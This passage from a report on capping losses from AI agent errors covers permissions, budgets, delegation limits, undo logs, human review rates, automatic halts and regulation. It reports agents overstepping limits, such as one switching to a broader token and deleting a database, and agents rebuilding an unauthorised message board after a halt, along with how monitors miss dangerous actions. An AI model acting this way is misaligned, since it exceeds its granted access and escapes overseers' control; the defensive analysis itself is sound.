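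The software that enforces the cap cannot distinguish wrong payments from correct ones, so it has to count all of them. If the agents normally make $50,000 of correct payments a day, a $5,000 cap will stop their work early in the morning. The company then has to hold a larger reserve, run fewer agents or have people approve whatever exceeds the cap. It also needs separate caps for other kinds of harm, such as deleted records.

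A shared cap also creates a single point of failure. If every payment passes through one program, a bug in that program could lift the limit for all the agents or stop all of them. The company can reduce the risk of unlimited spending by having its bank enforce a second limit, which is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Exposure is harder to cap across many companies because each firm can add up what its own agents might lose, but it cannot see how many other firms rely on the same model or would sell on the same signal. If a sharp fall in prices takes many trading agents to their firms' caps at the same moment, they will all stop buying just when sellers most need a buyer. Pan and colleagues include circuit breakers among the controls for failures of whole networks, but whoever sets them would have to consider the combined effect, which requires information about shared suppliers and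 positions that no single firm has.

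## Capping loss through permissions and budgets

A company cannot see how many other firms depend on the same AI model, but it decides what its own agents can do. Since the 1970s, security engineers have had a rule for this called least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. For example, a photo editor on a phone gets access to the photo library but not the microphone.

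Organizations often fall far short of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The paper also describes how an agent ends up with too much access. Suppose a user connects a coding agent to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of token and asks for a summary of the open issues in one project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would be safer, but the user's next request may be to fix a bug, which requires write permission.

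Unused permissions cause no trouble on an ordinary day, so nobody has much reason to remove them.

### Limits the model cannot waive

A company should not rely on the agent to choose the narrowest access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Every tool could do the job, but three had broader powers than necessary. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of the tasks.

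Agents were more likely to choose a broader tool after a narrower one returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also switched to a more powerful token after a credential error.

Newer models may do better, and instructions help a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a prompt about privilege cut one model's use of the broader tools from 45.2% to 41.2% of tasks on the same test. If the agent's credential lacks the broader permission, the agent can't use that access even if it prefers the broader tools.

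The firm with the refund agent could start by giving it read-only access, so that it can look up orders but not change them. A wrong lookup might still expose private data, but it would not move any money.

When the agent needs to change something, the firm could issue a credential that soon expires. Parkinson and colleagues suggest time limits such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. In their worked example, an agent repairing a program first reads the code to find the fault, then holds write access for only 6 minutes. Expiry is a good defence against forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS, but it does little to prevent fast mistakes, since a nine-second deletion fits within a 20-minute limit. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend banning actions whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use.

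The firm could also use separate identities for requesting and paying refunds. The agent's identity could only add refund requests to a queue. A conventional program with its own identity would hold the payment credential, look up the order, and pay only if the customer had spent that much. The agent then could not move money directly, whatever it wrote. This protects the firm only if the paying program checks each request against its own records instead of paying whatever arrives in the queue.

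Finally, the payment provider could limit the size of each refund and the number per minute. Many companies will have to arrange such limits themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents, concludes that these products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests; these guardrails can also make mistakes.

### A $500 cap for the refund agent

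To keep its average loss to $100 a day, the refund firm could tolerate only one error in a million while each error could send $100,000. A $500 cap cuts the loss per error by a factor of 200, so the firm can tolerate one error in 5,000. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed to support the claim that its error rate is low enough falls from three million to 15,000.

| Largest possible refund | Tolerable error rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 refunds a day |
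|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 8 years |
| $5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 5 months |
| $500 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 15 days |
| $50 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 1.5 days |

The firm can now finish testing a model before the vendor replaces it, although the agent is no more accurate than before. Because the firm can survive a loss of $20,000, its margin of safety for a single refund also rises from 0.2 to 40.

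The smallest cap is rarely the best one, because some customers are owed more than the cap allows, and staff have to handle those refunds. If five refunds a day exceed $500 and 50 exceed $50, a $500 cap would leave staff five refunds a day, while the lowest cap in the table, $50, would leave them 50.

### Small actions that add up

The margin of 40 holds only if the agent makes one mistake and stops. An agent stuck in a loop could send two $500 refunds a second, each within the cap, and reach $20,000 in 20 seconds. A limit of two refunds a minute, about three times the normal pace, would extend this to 20 minutes. That gives somebody a chance to notice, but the refunds continue if nobody does.

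A cumulative budget limits the total amount the agent can pay out. Suppose the agent normally pays out about $12,000 a day. A daily budget of $16,000 would leave room for a busy day, and even if every refund were wrong, the firm would lose less than the $20,000 it can survive. Its margin would be 1.25. The budget should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, the agent could pay out $16,000 just before midnight and another $16,000 just after.

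The budget software has to subtract the money before the payment goes out. If two copies of the agent both see that $500 is left and both spend it, the firm has overspent by $500. Before an action starts, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for budgets of computing resources, reserves the most that action could use. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it deducts the maximum. It also deducts what each action uses from the budgets of the agent that took it and every agent above it, so an agent can't gain a new budget by creating helpers.

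Restarting an agent must not refill its budget either. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) gives each piece of work one budget, and retrying, restarting or renaming the agent cannot create another. This would matter for an agent like Lobstar Wilde, which reportedly lost its record of the wallet's state when its session restarted. The wallet's own record of past spending would have survived the restart.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used a simulation to compare caps on single actions with a shared budget. In their example, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day. A price alert then gives every agent a good reason to buy at once. In all 300 runs, every order passed its own checks, but the company's total exposure exceeded the daily limit, averaging 2.4 times that amount. Exposure stayed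 within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

A shared budget kept every run within the company's limit, however many agents there were. Splitting a big order into many small ones made little difference, because the budget applied to total spending, not the number of orders. But when the budget equalled the limit, only 14% of the rush went through, and once the budget was used up, even routine purchases had to wait for the next period. Each agent had a good reason to buy, so some of the refusals would have cost a real company money.

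### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines permissions and budgets in a single design for agents that hand work to other agents. Muruaga is mainly concerned with attackers who hijack an agent, but the design also applies to honest mistakes because it checks the action and not the model's reasons for it.

When a person starts a task, software outside the model creates a signed record of what the session may do. Every tool call then goes through a gateway, which checks the call against this record and everything the agents have already done in the session. The gateway blocks any call that it cannot verify or that does not fit the task the person declared, so an agent asked to summarize emails cannot delete files.

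The record includes a session budget that limits how many times agents may pass the work on, the total blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains, and the cost of computing. If the budget allows two irreversible transfers, the gateway refuses a third.

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that the first agent has and the second agent's role also allows, so authority can't grow through delegation. For example, if a coordinating agent that may read and edit documents delegates to an agent whose role is to read documents and send emails, the second agent may only read documents. Bans accumulate, because the second agent has to obey its own bans and all those it inherits.

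Some of these bans cover combinations of actions that are allowed individually. An agent may need to read confidential contracts and to email people outside the company, but if it does both in one session, it could attach a contract by mistake. The gateway therefore keeps a list of forbidden pairs. Once the agent has read a confidential contract, the gateway blocks any outside email for the rest of the session. Longer forbidden sequences cover indirect routes, such as copying the contract into an ordinary document and then emailing that document.

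Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can cause a forbidden outcome, provided that every such outcome needs at least one pair on the list and the gateway checks actions one at a time. The proof is simple, since the gateway would refuse the second action of the pair. Writing a complete list is the hard part. In one set of 544 data-theft tests, the full list blocked every attempt, but after Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% succeeded.

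### A delegation in two steps

The other theorem in *Bounded Agents*, blast radius monotonicity, is that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it.

Number the participants along the chain, starting with the person at 0. Participant *i* has a set of permitted resources *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, a ceiling *c*<sub>*i*</sub> on total blast radius, and an amount *s*<sub>*i*</sub> already spent. Each resource has a blast score between 0 and 1. The participant's reach, *B*<sub>*i*</sub>, consists of the resources in *R*<sub>*i*</sub> with a score of at most *c*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>. The theorem is

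*B*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊆ *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

which means that everything within reach of one participant is also within reach of the one before.

The proof uses three facts about each step: the set of permitted resources can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall, and everything already spent counts against the new agent's ceiling. The remaining budget therefore cannot grow, so any resource that the new agent is permitted to use and has enough budget for was also permitted and within budget one step earlier. Repeating the argument extends this result to a chain of any length.

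Muruaga gives illustrative scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a live database. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each step. Suppose a person starts with a ceiling of 1.00 and delegates to a coordinating agent, which changes one calendar entry and then delegates to a helper. If all three have permission for all five resources, the budget alone limits them as follows:

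| | Person | Coordinating agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Already spent | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Remaining | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Within reach | All five | Calendar, team document | Calendar |

The helper can change two more calendar entries, which leaves it with 0.07, too little for a third. Without the inherited 0.14, it would have had 0.49 available and could have changed the team document.

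The theorem covers one chain at a time. If the coordinating agent had ten helpers and each received its own budget of 0.35, together they could spend 3.5. Preventing this requires charging all the helpers' spending to one account, as *Agent libOS* does.

### What the limits stopped and what they cost

Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 instances, some of which reuse the same tasks. In 609 of these instances, Muruaga inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate step, as if the model had chosen it, so the test measures the gateway and not the model's judgement.

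The gateway cut the success rate of destructive actions, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0% of the relevant cases. Unwanted changes, such as altering a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Attempts to send data out fell to zero. Eighteen harmful actions still got through. Fourteen were of a type that also fitted the user's task, like creating a calendar event, and four used a combination missing from the list.

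The test also measured usefulness on another 949 instances. Without the gateway, the agent completed about 84% of its tasks. When the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, or about one in six of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. When the test simulated that approval, completion fell by 8.6 points, or about one in ten. The drop varied by type of work. When the gateway refused every action that needed approval, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% for banking tasks but only from 59.8% to 55.7% for travel.

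These results come from simulated tasks, and Muruaga wrote both the design and the configuration for each kind of work. A company that chose its rules poorly could lose more useful work and stop fewer errors.

Tailoring permissions to each task has a similar drawback. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on office tasks at a fictional company. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%. But the model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, more than double the maximum Noyan set beforehand for real use. The 84.4% includes these wrongly withheld permissions, so it overstates the benefit.

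Asking users to write an agent's permission rules may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found, in an early sample of 94 people, that those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions case by case. The policy group had only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

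Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the main difficulty as finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job. As an example of limits making an agent more useful, they cite OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which can work without stopping for approval because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage it can do. Similarly, a company that would never let an agent issue unlimited refunds unsupervised might be comfortable letting it issue up to $500 at a time and $16,000 a day.

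### Budgets that rest on estimates

A budget for money is easy to define because the amount of a payment is also the most it can lose. Muruaga's blast scores depend on judgement. The score for a customer record is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72

where 0.6 is a rating for how many people or systems the resource affects, 0.7 for how hard a mistake is to reverse, and 1.0 for how sensitive the data is. This puts the record just out of the coordinating agent's reach, even before it has spent anything, because its ceiling is 0.70. If somebody had rated the first factor at 0.5, the score would have been 0.68 and the agent could have changed the record. The theorem would hold in both cases, since it guarantees only that reach does not grow along the chain.

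Like other impact scores, the scale also compresses very different losses into a narrow range, so a budget of 1.00 allows seven calendar changes or one change to the live database. The separate limit on irreversible effects helps if it is set to zero.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured the effect of wrong estimates. When their shared budget charged half the correct amount for each purchase, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the accounts showed the overrun. The agents completed only 5% of the purchases by value when the budget charged four times the correct amount. Overcharging is the safer mistake because staff soon notice when an agent stops working.

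Estimates that are right on average can still be wrong on the worst day. In another simulation, the event that set off the rush to buy also meant the company could recover only 25% of the money instead of 75%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, even though the budget still appeared intact.

### Least autonomy

Least privilege limits each agent's permissions separately. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a company should also consider what agents can do through one another. In this theory, one agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective authority includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, even through intermediaries.

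A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective authority extends too far across the company, someone has explicitly allowed each significant line of influence, and no two agents can combine their powers in a forbidden way. One forbidden combination occurs when an agent requesting access writes the evidence that the approving agent reads, because the first can then steer the second even though they have separate identities. The refund firm has the same reason to handle payments with conventional software that checks orders in the firm's own records.

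Parisel's method checks the design before anyone switches the agents on, while Muruaga's gateway checks each action as it happens, so a company could use both. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company with ten agents, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real one. Its thresholds are also policy choices. The method measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure, so it assigns a distance of zero between reading a database and deleting it. It can find unexpected routes to the database, but it can't replace a limit on what an agent may do there.

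### Mistakes within the limits

Permissions can only limit access that somebody knows about. Parkinson and colleagues say the most demanding assumption in their design is that all access is known, since tools may hold credentials that the central system never issued. Giving the PocketOS agent a narrow token for its assigned task would not have helped, because the agent could also read a file containing a broader one.

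Even a complete set of limits allows wrong choices within them, and Muruaga explicitly leaves these outside the design. The gateway checks the type of action and the resource, but not whether details such as the recipient or the amount are right. In 510 tests where a single permitted action could do the harm, 60.4% of the attempts still succeeded.

Permissions and budgets allow many ordinary errors. A support agent that deletes account 40127 instead of 40172 has permission to delete accounts, and the clerk asked it to delete one. A $300 refund to the wrong customer passes the $500 cap, fits the daily budget and matches the agent's declared task. If the payment program checks only that this customer once spent $300, it will send the money. A $200 cap would have blocked this refund, but also every correct refund between $200 and $500.

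## Undoing errors and stopping them in time

If an agent issues a wrong refund that no limit blocks, the total loss depends on whether anyone can reverse the refund and how many more wrong ones the agent issues before it stops.

### How long there is to react

For damage that builds up at a steady rate,

loss before the stop = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an automatic halt takes two seconds, while a person takes ten minutes: five to notice an alert, four to work out what it means and one to stop the agent.

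| Error | Rate of damage | Loss after 2 seconds | Loss after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent in a loop, two $500 refunds a second | $1,000 a second | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| The same loop, limited to two refunds a minute | $1,000 a minute | $1,000 at most | $10,000 |
| Knight Capital, at its average pace | $10 million a minute | About $330,000 | $100 million |
| The PocketOS deletion | All at once | Everything | Everything |

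The refund firm can survive a loss of $20,000, so a person can save it only if a rate limit has slowed the loop. At Knight, where the malfunction lasted 45 minutes, a person could have prevented much of the loss by disconnecting the system early. At PocketOS, one command did all the damage, so no reaction could have prevented it.

Software can be slow to detect a problem too, because a single odd reading may be noise. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a trading agent starts drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that keeps false alarms to one in a thousand needs about 35 readings to tell the drift from noise. At ten readings a second it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, but at one reading a second it would need 35 seconds, and the agent would already have passed the limit.

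### Delays, backups and logs

A delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows. People can undo any wrong deletion they notice within that period, whatever caused it. This protection fails if the agent also has permission to erase the hidden data early.

It also covers only deletions. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and studied the effects in the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 39% of these the agent deleted files, in 44% it overwrote or corrupted them, which a delay on deletion would not prevent, and in 17% it leaked secrets. Among the reports that recorded when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since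 people can't report damage they haven't found.

Backups can restore overwritten files as well as deleted ones, provided the agent's credentials cannot change or delete the backups. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's work. And if a company keeps 30 daily copies and an agent corrupts some prices two months before anyone notices, every copy contains the wrong prices. Of the cases Zhong and colleagues could classify, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss.

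A transaction log records each change, so that a company can reverse the bad changes and keep the good ones. Ideally a separate program does the reversing, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done is a poor choice to repair the damage. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked the agent to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

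*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design in which agents can propose changes to a project but cannot write to it. A conventional program checks each proposal, adds it to a permanent log and carries it out. In two software projects, with 49 and 86 logged events, replaying the log reproduced the project's recorded state. But the program never had to reject a proposal, and neither project tested recovery from damage. Replaying a log also cannot reverse effects outside the system. For example, if an agent halves a price by mistake and 200 customers order before anyone notices, restoring the price does not cancel the orders.

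YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, takes snapshots along the way, and shows the agent what each command changed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, so avoiding it depended on a careful user rejecting the changes. This is much better than what the public reports describe, where in 68% of the cases with a known reaction the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. The agents probably did better with YoloFS because it showed them the effects of their commands.

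A company can also stagger an agent's changes, as vendors stagger software updates. An agent that reprices 10,000 products might reprice 100 and wait a day before continuing. Rare errors are again easy to miss. If the agent would get 20 of the 10,000 prices wrong, a random 100 has an 18% chance of including one of them. Staggering also works only for actions that can be split into parts, so it wouldn't help when an agent deletes a whole volume at once.

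### How well people review agents' actions

Requiring a person's approval before an AI acts removes the need to stop the action in time, because the action doesn't start while the person is deciding. The value of this approval step depends on how often the person refuses harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the drop within sessions is hard to explain without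 fatigue or habit.

Reviewers did much better in smaller studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. An ordinary approval request describes only the sending, which looks fine. The fullest interface also quotes the user's restriction and shows that the file came from raw invoices.

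In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes.

| Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested actions among the requests | Share that reviewers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | Half | 45% |
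| Hossain and colleagues, fullest interface | Half | 76% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies…*, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The tasks differed, but the pattern suggests that people catch a larger share of bad requests when such requests are common. Bad requests are usually rare in real work, so the lowest figure may be closest to what a company should expect from a busy employee.

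Better information clearly helps, but it slows decisions. The median decision time for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary request to 33 with the fullest interface. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Volunteers shown the same facts in a plain chronological log refused 68% of unsafe requests, almost as many as with the fullest interface, and the study was too small to establish that the difference was real.

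Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often and cover more.

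Asking reviewers to check fewer actions could therefore improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in that model sending every action for review is less safe than sending fewer. The rates from Anthropic's test give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. A reviewer who sees all 500 refuses 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, so stops about 0.6 a day. If a program instead sends only the 50 actions it rates riskiest, and these include eight of the ten dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about 1.4 a day.

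Irreversibility is a sensible basis for choosing which actions to send for approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need approval for eight. The model classified each call without the context of the whole task, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps.

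Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Relying on interruptions instead of approvals is reasonable for work they can undo, but an interruption comes too late to stop a single irreversible command.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt acts without waiting for a person to react. It can stop an agent that exceeds its usual rate of refunds, or block a single command that looks dangerous. In Anthropic's test, a model that checks each command blocked 89% of the dangerous ones and did no worse as sessions grew longer.

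The human testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. If the testers' lapses had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the model missed seem to have been harder for people too.

This also exposes a weakness in how the product handles repeated blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, who will often be tired by then. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

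Halts usually fail over time because of false alarms. If a halt triggers on one safe action in 1,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, staff have to restart it ten times a day and will soon want to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold misses errors that build up slowly, such as overpaying every customer by 2%.

Monitoring also cannot stop an error unless someone acts on the alarm. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts how monitoring flagged an unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents had set up in July 2026. The company did not recognise its significance, and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the board, but within two days newly started agents had built another. The halt had removed the agents but left in place the shared credentials that let them communicate.

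### Stopping only the affected agents

When agents use one another's results, stopping the one that made the mistake may not be enough, and stopping all of them wastes good work. Airlock, a system Zhan and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to stop only the agents and actions that the error has reached.

Each computer in the system runs a supervising program, and agents have to send all their messages and outside actions through it. The program logs what each agent reads and produces, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a map of which agents used which results. When an alert identifies a faulty result, the coordinator follows the map forward to every agent that used it, directly or through others, and to the actions those agents could still take.

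Airlock can pause every affected agent in a full quarantine, or it can calculate the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the affected agents from any protected action, such as switching a device. The second method considers only restrictions whose orders can arrive before the action happens. Extra restrictions stay in place until every computer has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has caught up with the logs.

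In one experiment, a home assistant read a corrupted schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. By the time of the alert, it had sent seven and 13 more were pending, the first due 7.6 seconds later. Withdrawing the schedule stopped none of the 13 because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device stopped all 13 but also stopped an unrelated automation agent. Airlock, a selective method, stopped all 13 and left the automation agent running. It also let the assistant keep answering questions, but the answers still relied on the bad schedule because Airlock does not repair an agent's memory.

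Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls in two common tools for running several agents, Google's A2A and LangGraph.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
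| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective method | 42 of 42 | 100% |

When LangGraph returned to an earlier state, it repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions. If the external actions had been payments, it would have paid 25 bills twice.

Orders to stop take time to arrive. Zhan and colleagues planned for 400 milliseconds, but at the busiest site about one order in 100 took at least 2,299 milliseconds. That was fast enough to stop a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but an agent that makes two payments a second would make four or five more before such an order arrived. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through.

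The design broke down at a larger scale. With 63 simulated sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind the logs, and faulty actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. In those runs, Airlock at least never reported that it had contained the error.

The main results also exclude most of the time it takes to detect an error, because the researchers triggered the alerts themselves. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its allotted time, all within 0.65 seconds. A wrong entry in a schedule doesn't exceed either limit, so another system or a person has to detect it first.

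### When only prevention is enough

Nagaraj and Lee prove that no budget for detection and reversal is large enough to protect against some irreversible harm. In their model, a firm can pay for review, for ways to reverse or shrink the damage, and for prevention, which makes a type of action impossible for the agent. The firm limits its expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions.

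Let *p* be the share of sessions with an irreversible catastrophe and *θ* the least that one can cost. If *p* is below 1% and the firm uses no prevention, then

expected shortfall ≥ *θ* × *p* ÷ 0.01

In the example, the minimum catastrophic loss *θ* is $50,000 and the probability *p* of a catastrophe in a session is about 0.59%. Catastrophes therefore make up at least 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss across that 1% is at least about $30,000, compared with the firm's limit of $2,500. In the simulation this floor is higher, about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost well over the minimum. More review and better recovery can eliminate every other loss without lowering the floor. The cheapest arrangement that meets all the firm's limits prevents about 99% of the catastrophic harm, although prevention is the most expensive of the three measures.

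The proof assumes that neither review nor reversal affects the catastrophic loss. For reversal, this follows from the meaning of "irreversible". For review, it depends on how the system is built, and it does not hold in the simulation earlier in the same work, where review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it checks, including irreversible transfers. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that if review stops a share *q* of the catastrophes, the floor shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its former size.

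With *q* at 90%, the $148,000 floor falls to about $14,800, still about six times the limit. Review would have to stop at least 98.3% of catastrophes to bring the floor down to the $2,500 limit. With these illustrative numbers, prevention is therefore necessary unless review is nearly perfect. None of the measured reviewers came close to that. The best human result was 76%, and Anthropic's automatic check reached 89%, though on different kinds of action.

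The timing of a review therefore matters as much as its quality. A monitor that reads a payment log after the bank has sent the money has a *q* of zero, however accurate it is. If the bank holds each payment until an employee approves it, the employee has a chance to stop every mistake. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate authorisation outside the agent's control as prevention, because the agent can no longer make the payment alone. The employee can still approve a wrong payment, so a required approval meets a strict limit only if the approver is reliable enough.

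A waiting period has a different weakness because a payment on a 24-hour hold goes out if everyone is too busy to check it, while a payment that needs approval doesn't. Suppose the refund firm's agent requests ten wrong refunds. If an approver refuses 76% of them, an average of 2.4 go out. If the firm instead holds them overnight and catches 80% by comparing them with its order records, an average of two go out. Using both would reduce the average to about 0.5, provided the second check is as likely to catch the errors the approver misses as any others, and the approver doesn't become careless because a second check follows.

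Nagaraj and Lee extend their argument to monitors that watch agents as they work. If irreversible actions happen at an average rate *λ*, the chance of at least one in a period *T* is

1 − *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>

whatever the monitors do. This again rests on an assumption, that the action takes no time, so a monitor learns of it only once it is complete. A waiting period changes that. If a deletion takes effect 48 hours after the request, people can stop it as long as the times to detect, decide and halt add up to less than 48 hours.

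Some actions can't wait for approval or be delayed by a day. A controller that balances a power grid, for example, has to act within seconds. In such cases, the operator has to rule out dangerous commands in advance, with a separate protective system that blocks them if the AI model issues them.

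## Setting limits through regulation, liability and insurance

Caps, delays and approvals cost the deployer money, but much of the benefit may go to other people. When PocketOS lost its database, the rental firms had to deal with customers whose bookings were gone. A company that bears only part of the loss from its agent's mistakes has a reason to accept a thinner margin of safety than everyone affected would choose together.

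### The part of the loss that falls on others

Suppose a company stores booking records for 100 rental firms and uses an agent to delete outdated records. The company holds every deletion for two days so that staff can check it. Dropping the delay would save $50,000 a year but create a 1% chance each year that the agent permanently erases everything, which would do $20 million of damage. The company has only $2 million, so it would pay that much and go bankrupt. The rental firms and their customers would bear the other $18 million.

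| Effect of dropping the delay, per year | For the company | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Net result | $30,000 gain | $150,000 loss |

The company benefits overall from dropping the delay. Its margin of safety is 1 if it counts only its own loss, but 0.1 if it counts the whole loss.

Economists call the $18 million an external cost. Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem in a model of cyberattacks that spread between firms. Each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others, and the shortfall is larger when the harm can spread further. Nagaraj and Lee see this as a reason for regulation.

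The rental firms might solve the problem themselves. Their expected loss without the delay is $180,000 a year, so they should be willing to pay the company $50,000 to keep it. But they would have to know that the delay existed and what the agent could do without it, and even PocketOS, a software company, did not know what its own token could do.

### How hazardous industries set limits

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear engineer, proposed judging reactors by a curve that allows larger accidents only at lower frequencies. Regulators now use such frequency-consequence curves for chemical plants, dams and other hazards. When the harm is deaths, the limit usually has the form

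*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*<sup>*a*</sup>

where *F*(*N*) is how often per year an accident may kill at least *N* people, *C* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how much rarer the larger accidents have to be. If *a* is 1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a site's risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. Engineers often extend this single point to a line with *a* equal to 1. Dutch planners have used a line with *a* equal to 2 for sites that handle dangerous substances.

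| Deaths in one accident | Britain, extended line | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

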